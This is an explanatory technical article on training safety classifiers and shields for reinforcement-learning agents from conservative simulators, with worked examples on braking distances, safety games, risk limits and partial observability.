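# Training safety classifiers for reinforcement-learning agents in a conservative simulator

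## Why teach a safety classifier in a simulator that is not accurate?

A safety classifier is a learned function that takes a machine's observations, and sometimes the action it is about to take, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Engineers can use one to keep a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, from doing harm while it learns. Training the classifier requires labelled examples, including examples of danger, which engineers want to avoid collecting on a real car or drone. If there is also no accurate model of the real system, the labels can come from a conservative simulator, a program that imitates the system but errs towards danger by allowing every outcome the real system can produce and usually others too. The approach has no settled name and draws on work on shielding, reachability analysis (computing which states a system can reach) and the transfer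 of learned behaviour from simulation to reality.

### Learning by trial and error

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in Communications of the ACM, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues explain reinforcement learning using the example of a delivery drone. The state is everything that affects what happens next, such as the drone's position, the wind and any other aircraft nearby. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the state, and picks an action, such as flying north. It then gets a reward, a number that is positive for a delivered package and negative for a crash. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to increase its total reward.

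To find out which actions earn reward, the agent has to try some whose results it does not yet know. This exploration can cause harm, because a negative reward for crashing teaches the agent nothing until it has crashed. As Tappler et al. (2022) put it, the agent "needs to explore unsafe behavior in order to learn that it is unsafe". In a video game, the agent loses a life or some points, but a real drone that flies into a wall may end the experiment or hurt someone.

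Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that common exploration rules, such as occasionally picking a random action or treating untried actions as if they were good, make no attempt to avoid catastrophe. They thought more sophisticated exploration could be even worse, because a bad plan followed consistently over many steps can do more damage than random actions. Engineers often hard-code an override, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well if the designers can list in advance everything that might go wrong, but Amodei and colleagues did not expect anyone to be able to do that for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

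### Shields and the model behind them

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the environment executes them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, worked the idea out for learning agents, with the shield either restricting the agent's choice beforehand or correcting it afterwards. An action counts as safe only if the agent can go on avoiding failure after it, whatever the environment does, so the shield has to plan ahead. (A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge.)

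Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to spare the valve. These facts are enough to show that the shield must forbid opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres and bring a tank at 94 litres to 100. The agent's task is to save heating energy. To do this it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level, which the shield does not need to take into account.

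The shield does need a model of the environment, and the classical premise is that this model captures everything relevant to safety. Könighofer and colleagues write, "The guarantees provided by the shield are always relative to the world model." They use "world model" to mean the formal model from which designers compute the shield, though elsewhere the term usually means a model that a machine has learned from data. If the model wrongly represents a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

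Accurate models of physical systems are hard to obtain. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) describes the original shielding method's assumptions as quite restrictive and much of the later work as an effort to relax them. Tools have become more convenient. The one in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model with a single function call, and the user never has to look at it, but its environments are small grid worlds, which are computer programs rather than physical systems. Some industries have good simulators of real machines, but most robots lack one. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) assumes a well-calibrated, high-fidelity simulator and points to robots in space, mines and nuclear facilities, where operators already train on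 one.

### What a crude model can still decide

The tank model was already crude, since it gave only limits on the inflow at any moment. Alshiekh and colleagues require an abstraction that is "conservative with respect to the behavior of the real MDP", where MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment. The abstraction may therefore be coarse, provided it includes everything that can really happen. If an action avoids failure under every outcome the simulator allows, and the real outcome is one of these, then the action avoids failure in reality too. However, an action that fails in the simulator may be harmless in reality.

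Finding the best policy requires more information than judging safety, because the agent must also compare the average rewards of safe routes. Those rewards depend on how often the wind gusts as well as how hard it can gust. A drone trained in a simulator where the wind always blows the wrong way would take a detour every time.

Control engineers drew this distinction before anyone shielded a learning agent. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) states that approximate models are enough to establish stability but "optimality requires accurate models". Its controller therefore uses two models of the same system, a simple linear one with a fixed bound on its error and one that improves as data come in. At each step, the controller plans a short way ahead and chooses the inputs that look best under the improving model, from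 among those that keep the simple model within its limits for every error inside the bound. Aswani and colleagues deliberately kept the limits on the simple model in case the learned one was wrong.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested a similar approach on hardware. A quadrotor (a small four-rotor helicopter) learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Their safety analysis modeled it as a point mass and bounded the effects that this model leaves out. The quadrotor learned a suitable controller without crashing, though a second mechanism also checked for signs that the bound no longer held.

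Könighofer and colleagues exaggerated much further. In a grid world with two drones, they computed the shield as if the second drone were trying to ram the first. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent took to reach a similar reward. Extreme pessimism about one danger therefore need not stop an agent from learning its task. But a grid world has no reality gap, the field's term for any difference between a simulator and the real system, so the result doesn't show how such a shield would perform outdoors.

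None of these groups trained a classifier. They derived their safety checks from explicit models, using methods that require far more computation as systems grow more complex. It is an inference from their work that a classifier trained on labels from a conservative simulator gives similar protection, and this holds only as far as the classifier reproduces those labels, including in situations between its training examples. The reason to accept this weaker assurance is mostly practical. One could instead run the simulator alongside the agent and look ahead from every state, but *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) lists two drawbacks: the simulation may need too much computation to run during operation, and looking ahead a fixed number of steps misses any harm that occurs later. With a classifier, the long simulations happen beforehand, and each decision then requires one evaluation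 of a learned function.

### The 2016 proposal and its successors

Amodei and colleagues had already suggested, as one of several routes to safer exploration, that an agent might "learn about danger in simulation" and then explore more cautiously in the real world. They offered no algorithm or experiment for this, and they did not propose a simulator that overstates danger. They thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly.

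In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) let an agent learn what is safe in one set of tasks and environments, then used that knowledge to constrain it in new ones. Across navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a robot hand, this method led to substantially fewer falls and dropped objects than standard methods.

*SPiDR* (2025) builds the pessimism into the simulation itself. It starts from domain randomisation, the common practice of training in many randomly varied versions of a simulator, which often fails to keep a policy within its safety limits outside the simulation. SPiDR raises the predicted cost of an action wherever the versions predict different outcomes, so the policy learns to avoid situations that the simulator represents badly. The size of this penalty has to be tuned. A competing paper, *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with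 Lifetime Validity* (2026), objects that SPiDR needs a different setting for each environment, and that choosing it requires some knowledge of the system that the simulator fails to describe.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) probably came closest to realising the 2016 idea on a real machine, a remote-controlled race car. They tolerate poor performance during learning, but not a breach of safety. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It started with a cautious policy from a physics simulator and went on learning on the track, where the cautious policy took over as soon as a pessimistic estimate of future cost exceeded the budget. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of the cautious policy and kept to the safety constraint throughout. As with the water tank, the proof assumes that the cautious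 policy is safe under every model the designers consider possible, including the true one.

Labels for a safety classifier can also come from human judgement, as in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (2016), but people may be too slow to judge every action. They can come from recorded failures, such as the robot falls in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), but those failures have to happen first. They can also come from a model that the agent builds online, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), but the safety theorem for dynamic shielding applies only once there is enough data for a correct model.

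### Two errors with different costs

Whatever the source of its labels, a classifier can be wrong in two ways.

| | Classifier outputs "safe" | Classifier outputs "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is safe** | Correct: the agent goes ahead | False-unsafe error: the agent loses a harmless option |
| **The action is unsafe** | False-safe error: the agent goes ahead and may cause harm | Correct: the shield steps in |

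A false-safe error can destroy a robot or kill someone, and later learning can't undo that harm. A false-unsafe error usually just wastes time or reduces reward, and the designers can still correct it. A conservative simulator exaggerates danger, which reduces false-safe errors but causes some harmless actions to be labeled "unsafe". Fisac and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in how designers set bounds on the model's error. Generous bounds shrink the region where the agent may act freely, while tight bounds may not cover the vehicle's actual behavior, in which case the safety guarantee no longer applies.

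Too many false-unsafe errors can lower the agent's reward. In a second grid world from Könighofer and colleagues, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings. Agents with these shields learned faster and got more reward than the zero-risk agent or one with no shield, but they had more violations than the zero-risk agent.

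*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) reports a more drastic test, which simulated one step with random actions from every safe state in a dataset and labelled all the resulting states unsafe. Averaged over the controllers tested, the filter trained on these labels did worse than no filter, although it helped one controller in two of the environments. This is probably because nearly identical states had opposite labels, so the classifier had no sensible boundary to learn. A simulator can therefore be too pessimistic to be useful, even for safety.

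A well-placed boundary may barely reduce task performance. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), an indoor robot reached its goal in 61.1% of 18 real-world episodes both with and without its shield. The shield intervened in only 7.8% of steps but reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 27.8% to zero. However, 18 episodes is a small sample. A robot with a true collision rate of 15% per episode would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 18 episodes without a collision.

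### From definition to real system

Where an error comes from is often hard to see from the classifier alone, because the classifier sits in the middle of a chain:

definition → sensing → simulator → labels → classifier → shield → real system

The designer defines which outcomes count as failure and from which states the agent can still be sure of avoiding them. The sensors must provide enough information to distinguish those states from the rest. A conservative simulator generates what might follow from each state or action, and the labels come from these runs. The classifier learns from the labels, the shield acts on the classifier's output, and the agent then operates in the real system, which the simulator only partly resembles. Errors at each step carry over to the steps after it. If the simulated car brakes better than the real one, some unsafe states near the cliff are labeled safe,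 and even a classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly will let the car go over the edge.

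## What makes a state or an action unsafe?

A failure state is one in which harm has already happened, and engineers can usually list the harms they want to prevent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the examples of a robot colliding with nearby objects, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. In a dangerous state, no harm has happened yet, but the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a failure state. They give the example of a car that has not hit the pedestrian in front of it but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once. A state is safe if the agent can act in some way that avoids failure whatever the environment does. The unsafe states are the failure states and the dangerous states.

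Thomas and colleagues ask engineers to specify only the failure states. Finding the dangerous states requires knowledge of how the system moves, which a simulator can supply.

Authors use these words differently. Könighofer and colleagues call a failure state "unsafe", while Thomas and colleagues call it a "safety violation" and a dangerous state "irrecoverable". *Inevitable collision states*, a paper on robot navigation, defines its title term as states from which the robot eventually collides whatever path it follows. This term is narrower than "dangerous" if chance plays a part. A drone beside a building in gusty wind is in a dangerous state if a gust could push it into the wall, but a collision is not inevitable because the gust may never come.

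A state can be safe without being useful. The textbook page *The region of inevitable collision* describes a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot reverse. The car is trapped, but its state is safe because it can stop and stay there without hitting anything.

Some requirements also depend on what happened earlier. In the water-tank example, each valve setting must last three seconds, so the state has to include a timer as well as the water level. Könighofer and colleagues note that engineers can convert any safety property into failure states in this way. A safety property is a requirement whose violation shows up in a finite record of events. "The battery must not run out before the drone arrives" is a safety property, but "the drone must eventually reach its destination" is not, because a drone that hasn't arrived might still arrive later.

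### Working backwards from failure

Könighofer and colleagues find the dangerous states by working backwards from the failure states. Their example is a drone on a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. Cells 5A and 5B contain a building, so entering either is a failure. The wind blows from the southwest, so a drone that tries to fly north or east may end up in the cell to the northeast instead.

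They ignore how likely this is and treat the flight as a game between two players. The drone picks a direction, then the environment picks one of the outcomes the wind allows. The drone wins this safety game if it never enters a failure state. The computation has three steps:

1. Put all failure states into a set.
2. Add every state in which each available action leaves the environment at least one move into the set.
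3. Repeat step 2 with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing.

Cell 4A is directly west of the building. The worked example considers only flying north or east. If the drone flies east from 4A, it enters 5A or 5B and crashes either way. If it flies north, it should reach 4B, but the wind can push it into 5B. Both actions can end in a crash, so the first round adds 4A to the set. The second and third rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two and three steps. From 3A, for instance, flying east leads to 4A or 4B and flying north leads to 3B or 4B. If 4B is already in the set, 3A belongs in it too, because the wind can push the drone into 4B whichever way it flies.

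In symbols, with F for the failure states and U for the growing set:

U₀ = F

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ {s : for every action a, some environment move e leads from s into Uₖ}

The computation stops at a fixed point, where Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ. This must happen because there are finitely many states and each earlier round adds at least one. Könighofer and colleagues report that the time required grows linearly with the size of the graph of states and moves.

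Every state outside the final set is safe, because it has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie outside the set too. The agent can take such an action in each state it reaches, and so stay outside the set forever. An action is safe if every outcome the environment can produce is a safe state. Game theorists call the set of safe states the winning region.

Which actions are safe depends on whether the agent or its environment moves first. In the grid, the wind acts after the drone chooses a direction. Alshiekh and colleagues instead define a game in which the environment moves first and the system responds. A drone that can measure a gust before choosing may have safe actions that an uninformed drone lacks, so the agent has to observe events in the same order in the simulator as in the real system.

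### A robot in front of a wall

Consider a robot driving straight at a wall. Its speed is v, its distance from the wall is d and its brakes slow it by b. Failure means reaching the wall while still moving. Under full braking the robot stops after v/b seconds, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so it needs a distance of v²/(2b). The state is safe when

v²/(2b) ≤ d

With b = 4 m/s², the robot needs 1.5 seconds and 4.5 metres to stop from 6 m/s. If it is 3 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not crashed yet, but it will hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s even if it immediately brakes fully.

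Suppose a classifier detects only immediate harm. It checks the robot every 0.1 seconds and outputs "unsafe" if the robot would hit the wall before the next check. At 6 m/s the robot covers 0.6 metres between checks, so the first warning comes when the robot is less than 0.6 metres from the wall. Even with full braking from there, it hits the wall at 5.6 m/s or more. The warning is correct, but it comes almost 4 metres too late to prevent the collision.

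A safe state can also have unsafe actions. At 6 m/s and 5 metres from the wall, the robot can stop with half a metre to spare. If it keeps its speed for 0.1 seconds, it will be 4.4 metres away and need 4.5 metres to stop, so this action is unsafe. If it brakes instead, it will be 4.42 metres away at 5.6 m/s and need only 3.92 metres. A classifier that evaluates only the current state would output "safe" for both actions, and a shield that intervenes only after an "unsafe" output would act too late. The shield has to evaluate the state that the proposed action leads to.

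At 12 m/s the same robot would need 18 metres to stop, four times as far as at half that speed. *The region of inevitable collision* shows that the dangerous region in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed. If a robot has no momentum and stops the instant its motors do, the only unsafe states are the collisions themselves.

The stopping time also limits how far ahead we need to predict. If the robot never exceeds 6 m/s, a crash from any dangerous state will come within 1.5 seconds. Thomas and colleagues assume that such a limit exists. In their experiments with simulated walking and running robots, predicting ten steps ahead worked slightly better than predicting five. Predicting further ahead covers more dangers, but errors accumulate with each step. The assumption is less helpful for a drone that has flown too far to get home on its remaining battery, because the failure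 may be many minutes away.

### Measuring how safe a state is

Reachability analysis replaces the yes-or-no label with a number. It starts from a margin l(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. For the robot, the margin can be the distance to the wall, with negative values for positions beyond the wall's surface. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the robot will encounter from now on if it acts as well as possible. If each action has only one outcome, V satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

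V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(next state) }

The maximum selects the action with the best prospects, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way, so a good outcome later can't offset a collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a large enough reward for a delivery could offset a crash.

For the braking robot the solution is V = d − v²/(2b). At 6 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, V is 5.5, because the robot can stop with 5.5 metres to spare. At 3 metres V is −1.5, because it would need another 1.5 metres. The sign of V is the label: negative means unsafe. (Some authors also count zero as unsafe, which here would exclude a robot that comes to rest exactly at the wall.)

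One can compute V by starting with V = l and applying the equation repeatedly. The region where V is negative then grows backwards from the failure states, like the set in the safety game. A computer can do this on a grid of points if there are few state variables. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) compares its results with grid-based values for a simulated car whose three variables are its two position coordinates and its heading. With 50 values per variable, this grid requires 125,000 points. Six variables would require more than 15 billion, which is the main reason to learn V from simulator runs instead.

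Learning introduces a complication. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the undiscounted equation does not give a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not bring different starting guesses closer to the same answer. If l is never below −10, for example, then V = −10 everywhere satisfies the equation, although it would make every state unsafe. Researchers have therefore used a discount factor γ, a number below 1, since 2019:

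V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(next state) }

This equation has a unique solution, but the solution's sign can be wrong. Let l be −1 in failure states and +1 elsewhere, which is how Seo and Bajcsy labelled their simulated car's camera images. If the agent can delay an unavoidable failure by at most k steps, the equation gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. This is positive once γᵏ falls below one half, which happens at 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and at 69 steps for γ = 0.99. A robot travelling at 6 m/s, 4.2 metres from the wall, can't avoid hitting it, but under full braking it doesn't crash until the twelfth 0.1-second step, so with γ = 0.9 its label would be "safe".

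The 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes the discounted solution as a good but inexact approximation. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation whose only solution matches the reachability value exactly, and its numerical results closely matched conventional solutions. Until such equations are more widely used, it is sensible to choose γ based on how long a failure can take to occur.

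### Adding the worst case

The equation so far assumes that each action has one outcome. To allow for wind, slippery floors and other influences outside the agent's control, one adds a disturbance d̂ and takes its worst possible value:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over d̂ of V(next state) }

This is the same safety game, but the result is a number instead of a yes or no. The agent chooses first, and the disturbance can respond to that choice but can't anticipate later ones. If gusts could accelerate the braking robot forward by up to 1 m/s², its worst-case braking would be 3 m/s² instead of 4, and stopping from 6 m/s would take 6 metres instead of 4.5.

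Averaging over possible outcomes can hide an unsafe one. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state with V = 3 or one with V = −1. The average is 1, which appears safe, but the agent ends up in an unsafe state half the time. Seo and Bajcsy tested this with a simulated car whose steering could reverse at random, so that a right turn meant to avoid an obstacle might become a left turn into it. A safety filter that used the average missed 13% of the unsafe states, while one trained against the worst plausible outcome missed 4.6%. When the disturbance pushed the car off its path instead, the filters missed 34% and 6.6% respectively.

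The worst-case filter also judged more safe states unsafe than the average-case filter did, 3.7% compared with 0.6% with the reversing steering. Both filters used a learned model of the car, so some of these errors come from learning rather than from the choice between average and worst case.

### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no action is safe in the worst case. Könighofer and colleagues mention sensors, which rarely fail but could fail at any time. Ignoring this possibility is too optimistic, but if designers assume that the sensors always fail, the agent can do nothing. Designers can instead set a risk limit ε and a horizon of h steps. An action is then safe if an agent that acts as safely as possible after it has a probability of at most ε of reaching a failure state within h steps.

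The calculation works backwards in a similar way to the safety game, but it averages over the wind's outcomes instead of taking the worst. Write x(s, h) for the lowest probability of failure from state s within h steps. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. Otherwise it is the smallest value, over all actions, of the average of x(next state, h − 1). Suppose the wind diverts the drone 5% of the time. From cell 4A, flying east is certain to end in a crash. Flying north gives Könighofer and colleagues' formula

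x(4A, h) = 0.95 · x(4B, h − 1) + 0.05 · 1

If 4B carries no further risk, the result is 5%. Under the worst-case definition, 4A is dangerous, but with a risk limit of 5% the drone could fly north from it.

Without a horizon, small recurring risks would make almost everything unsafe. If each step carries an unavoidable 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over 1,000 steps and more than 99.99% over 10,000. Over unlimited time, failure is certain, so no state or action could meet a risk limit below 100%. Könighofer and colleagues suggest matching the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

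A fixed limit has another problem: in a bad enough situation, every action exceeds it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it may take any. With δ = 0.5 it may accept up to twice the lowest available risk.

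This relative limit always leaves at least one action, but it can be too strict in safe conditions and too lenient in dangerous ones. If the safest action has a 0.1% risk, the relative limit blocks an action with a 1% risk that a fixed limit of 5% would allow. If the safest action has a 20% risk, the relative limit allows an action with a 35% risk. Jansen and colleagues found that agents with relative limits performed better and had fewer violations than unshielded agents in Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse. These results are useful evidence about average behaviour, but they do not establish a limit on total risk.

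### A limit on each action or on the whole run

Könighofer and colleagues use a four-step example to show that limiting the risk of each action does not keep the whole run within the same limit. At each step, the agent can choose A, which carries no risk, or B, which has a 10% chance of failure. The designers want the probability of failure over the four steps to be at most 10%, so the agent may choose B only once.

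Suppose the agent has chosen B at the first step and survived. From its present position, the shield should allow B again, because the agent could then choose A for the rest of the run and its remaining risk would be 10%. Könighofer and colleagues adopt this rule because it is based on what can still happen. But the same reasoning applies at every step, so the shield also allows an agent to choose B four times, with a probability of failure of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

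To keep the risk over the whole run within 10%, a shield can record that the agent has already taken its risk and block B from then on. Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. The objection is reasonable if the designers care only about this particular drone's future. If they are responsible for a thousand flights, they should expect about 340 failures under the first rule, which ignores past risk, and at most 100 under the second, which seems a good reason to take past risk into account.

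Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that memory doesn't completely solve the problem. Ideally, a shield would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can do both.

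In their proof, the limit on the chance of failure is 50%, and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one that always causes failure. An agent that would choose the fatal action only in the first room has a 50% chance of failure, which is within the limit. An agent that would choose it in both rooms is certain to fail. When an agent in the first room is about to choose the fatal action, the shield cannot distinguish between these two agents, because they differ only in what they would do in the other room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable agent. If it allows the action here and, for the same reason, in the other room, the second agent always fails.

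Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever it did not go, and adds up the extra risk the agent took along its actual path. This works well in the four-step example, where the first B uses up the whole 10% and the shield blocks the second, but with the two rooms it allows both fatal actions. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the path not taken. This keeps every agent within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the same actions as a classical shield with no tolerance for risk. They also prove that shields with a relative limit can lack even the weaker guarantees that these two shields provide.

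Another option is to decide in advance where the agent may take its risk. In the two-room example, the shield could allow the fatal action in the first room and forbid it in the second. This would keep every agent within the 50% limit, and allowing any more behaviour would break it. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated and prove that one always exists, though approaching it can require a large record of past choices.

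A classifier that receives only the current state and the proposed action can't apply a rule that depends on earlier risks unless the designers add those risks to its input. In the four-step example, they could instead label B "safe" at the first step and "unsafe" at the other three. This keeps the whole run within 10%, but it prevents the agent from taking its one risk at the third step instead.

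## How can danger be recognised from sensor data?

Whether a state is safe depends on quantities such as speed, distance and temperature, but a classifier receives camera images, range readings or joint angles, which may not reveal them. Engineers call a system partially observable if its sensors leave its state uncertain. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax rose above 72°C. A colour camera can show that wax has melted, but not how hot it is. A safety filter that received only colour images let the wax overheat in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also received infrared images prevented overheating in all 20.

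### One observation, several states

Suppose the braking robot measures its distance from the wall every 0.1 seconds, with an error of up to 0.05 metres. Two successive readings are 5.6 and 5.0 metres, so the robot appears to be moving at 6 m/s. But the true distances could be 5.65 and 4.95 metres, which would make the speed 7 m/s, or 5.55 and 5.05 metres, which would make it 5 m/s. (This assumes a steady speed between the readings.)

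With brakes that slow it by 4 m/s², the robot needs about 3.1 metres to stop from 5 m/s, 4.5 metres from 6 m/s and 6.1 metres from 7 m/s. It is therefore safe at 5 or 6 m/s, but at 7 m/s it can't avoid the wall. The two readings fit all three states, so a classifier given only these readings can't learn to tell the states apart.

The cautious rule is to call an observation unsafe if any state consistent with it is unsafe. Let S(o) be the set of states that could have produced the observation o, and let V(s) be the safety value, which is negative in unsafe states. The rule gives the observation the lowest of these values:

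V(o) = min over s in S(o) of V(s)

In the example, the lowest value is 4.95 − 6.125 = −1.175, so the observation is unsafe. The robot has to treat an estimated speed of 6 m/s as 7 m/s and assume it is 0.05 metres closer to the wall than the latest reading indicates. The reading must therefore be at least 6.175 metres. With perfect sensors, 4.5 metres would be enough. An error of 0.05 metres per reading adds almost 1.7 metres to the required distance, nearly all of it because of the uncertain speed.

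The rule prevents false-safe errors only if S(o) includes the true state, so designers need a reliable bound on the sensor error. It also produces a false-unsafe error whenever the true state is one of the harmless ones. Better information reduces these errors. If the robot compares readings taken half a second apart, the same measurement errors leave the speed uncertain by only ±0.2 m/s, and a reading of 4.86 metres is enough. This works only if the robot kept a steady speed for the whole half second or the calculation accounts for any changes.

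### Locating objects and checking a rule

One way to recognise danger in images is to extract the few quantities that matter for safety and apply an explicit rule to them. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, trained an object detector to find the positions of the agent and any hazards in an image. They needed only one picture of each object, which they pasted onto a background in many positions and orientations to create training images. A separate rule then checks the agent's proposed action against the detected positions. If the action fails, the system picks a random action from those that pass.

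Hunt and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the rule before learning began. One of their examples is a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle. Suppose it moves at speed v, brakes at b and wants to accelerate at a for the next T seconds. With d for the measured distance and ε for a margin that covers errors in the measured positions, their condition is equivalent to

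vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) < d − ε

The left side adds the distance travelled during the T seconds to the distance needed to stop afterwards. For the braking robot at a steady 6 m/s, with T = 0.1 seconds, it comes to 5.1 metres. The formula has no margin for errors in speed, so designers who estimate speed from noisy positions have to add one. If the true speed might be 7 m/s, for example, the left side rises to 6.825 metres.

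Hunt and colleagues tested the system in four simulated tasks with simple 2D graphics. An unprotected learning algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task during training. The same algorithm with the safety check took none, and its final reward was similar in three tasks and higher in the fourth. The agent could still use the whole image to pursue rewards, so the detector didn't have to recognise objects that mattered only for the task.

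This design assumes that the image shows every object relevant to safety and that the detector locates each one to within a known error. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which seems fair for their test graphics. On a real street, a detector might miss a pedestrian completely, and a margin around detected objects would not protect that pedestrian.

### Keeping track of every possible state

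Earlier observations can rule out states that the latest one leaves open. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, keep a set of all states that the system could be in, given every action and observation so far. They call this set the belief support and update it after each action in two steps:

1. Replace each state in the set with all the states that the action could lead to.
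2. Remove any state that could not have produced the new observation.

In the grid world with the building, a drone that flies east from cell 3A may end up in 4A or 4B. If a sensor then reports that the drone is in row A, 4A is the only possible position. Updating the set of possible positions this way requires a list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

Checking each state in the set separately is not enough, because an action that is safe in one state may be unsafe in another. For example, a fixed-wing drone, which can't hover, might be flying towards a building in fog, with a mast to its left or right. Its sensors can't detect which side the mast is on. Both possible states are safe by the definition used so far, because the drone could turn away from the mast, but neither turn is safe in both states. Carr and colleagues therefore allow an action only if, whatever the next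 observation is, the agent can still avoid failure with a single plan that works for every state in the updated set. This makes no difference for the braking robot, because full braking is the best action at every speed.

They prove that such a shield also works in the real system if the model allows every transition that can really happen, even if it also allows impossible ones. This extends the argument for a conservative simulator to agents with incomplete information. But the proof assumes that the model and the real system have the same sensors. If the model rules out a reading that the real sensor gives in the true state, the second step will remove that state from the set, and the shield will no longer take it into account. Designers who are unsure about a sensor should therefore make the simulated one less accurate than the real one, so that the true state stays in the set.

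The guarantee for models with extra transitions covers only avoiding failure. Carr and colleagues found that a shield that only prevents failure may block every action, so they also require that the agent can still reach its goal. To guarantee this, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible in reality, because the agent can't follow a route to the goal that exists only in the model.

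In experiments on six small grid worlds, the shield kept the agents safe during learning. Agents that had no shield but received the belief support (the set of states they might be in) as an extra input still made unsafe choices. This makes sense because the set describes where the agent might be now, but not what could happen next. The main obstacle to using this method on larger problems is the number of possible sets. A system with 30 states has more than a billion such sets, and a camera image can depend on far more than 30 states.

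### Judging safety inside a learned model

In a third design, a neural network learns a useful description of the state. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a latent, and a second network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. The two networks together form a world model. A classifier can then evaluate both predicted latents and those encoded from real images.

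*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* introduced this approach as latent shielding in 2021. It trains the classifier alongside the world model, using recorded violations. Before each action, the shield simulates several possible futures and blocks the action if too many contain a violation. In a grid world with a new layout in every episode, the trained agent averaged 4.5 violations per episode with the shield and 33.7 without it. During training, though, the shield reduced total violations only from 15,309 to 14,018, because the agent has to enter unsafe states before the classifier can learn to recognise them.

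The simulated futures in that grid world were only two steps long. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) removed this limit by solving the discounted safety Bellman equation inside the world model. People label only the images that show a failure, and reinforcement learning in the world model finds the dangerous states. In one test, a simulated robot pushed two blocks hard enough to topple them. The failure classifier responded at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the learned safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

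Nakamura and colleagues also tested their filter on a simulated car for which they could calculate the correct labels. Using an image and the car's heading, the filter missed 1.4% of the unsafe states and rejected 2.7% of the safe ones. A filter that learned from the car's exact position and heading missed 5% and rejected 1%. Learning from images therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here, but the image showed the car's position clearly and a sensor supplied the heading, so the filter had all the important information.

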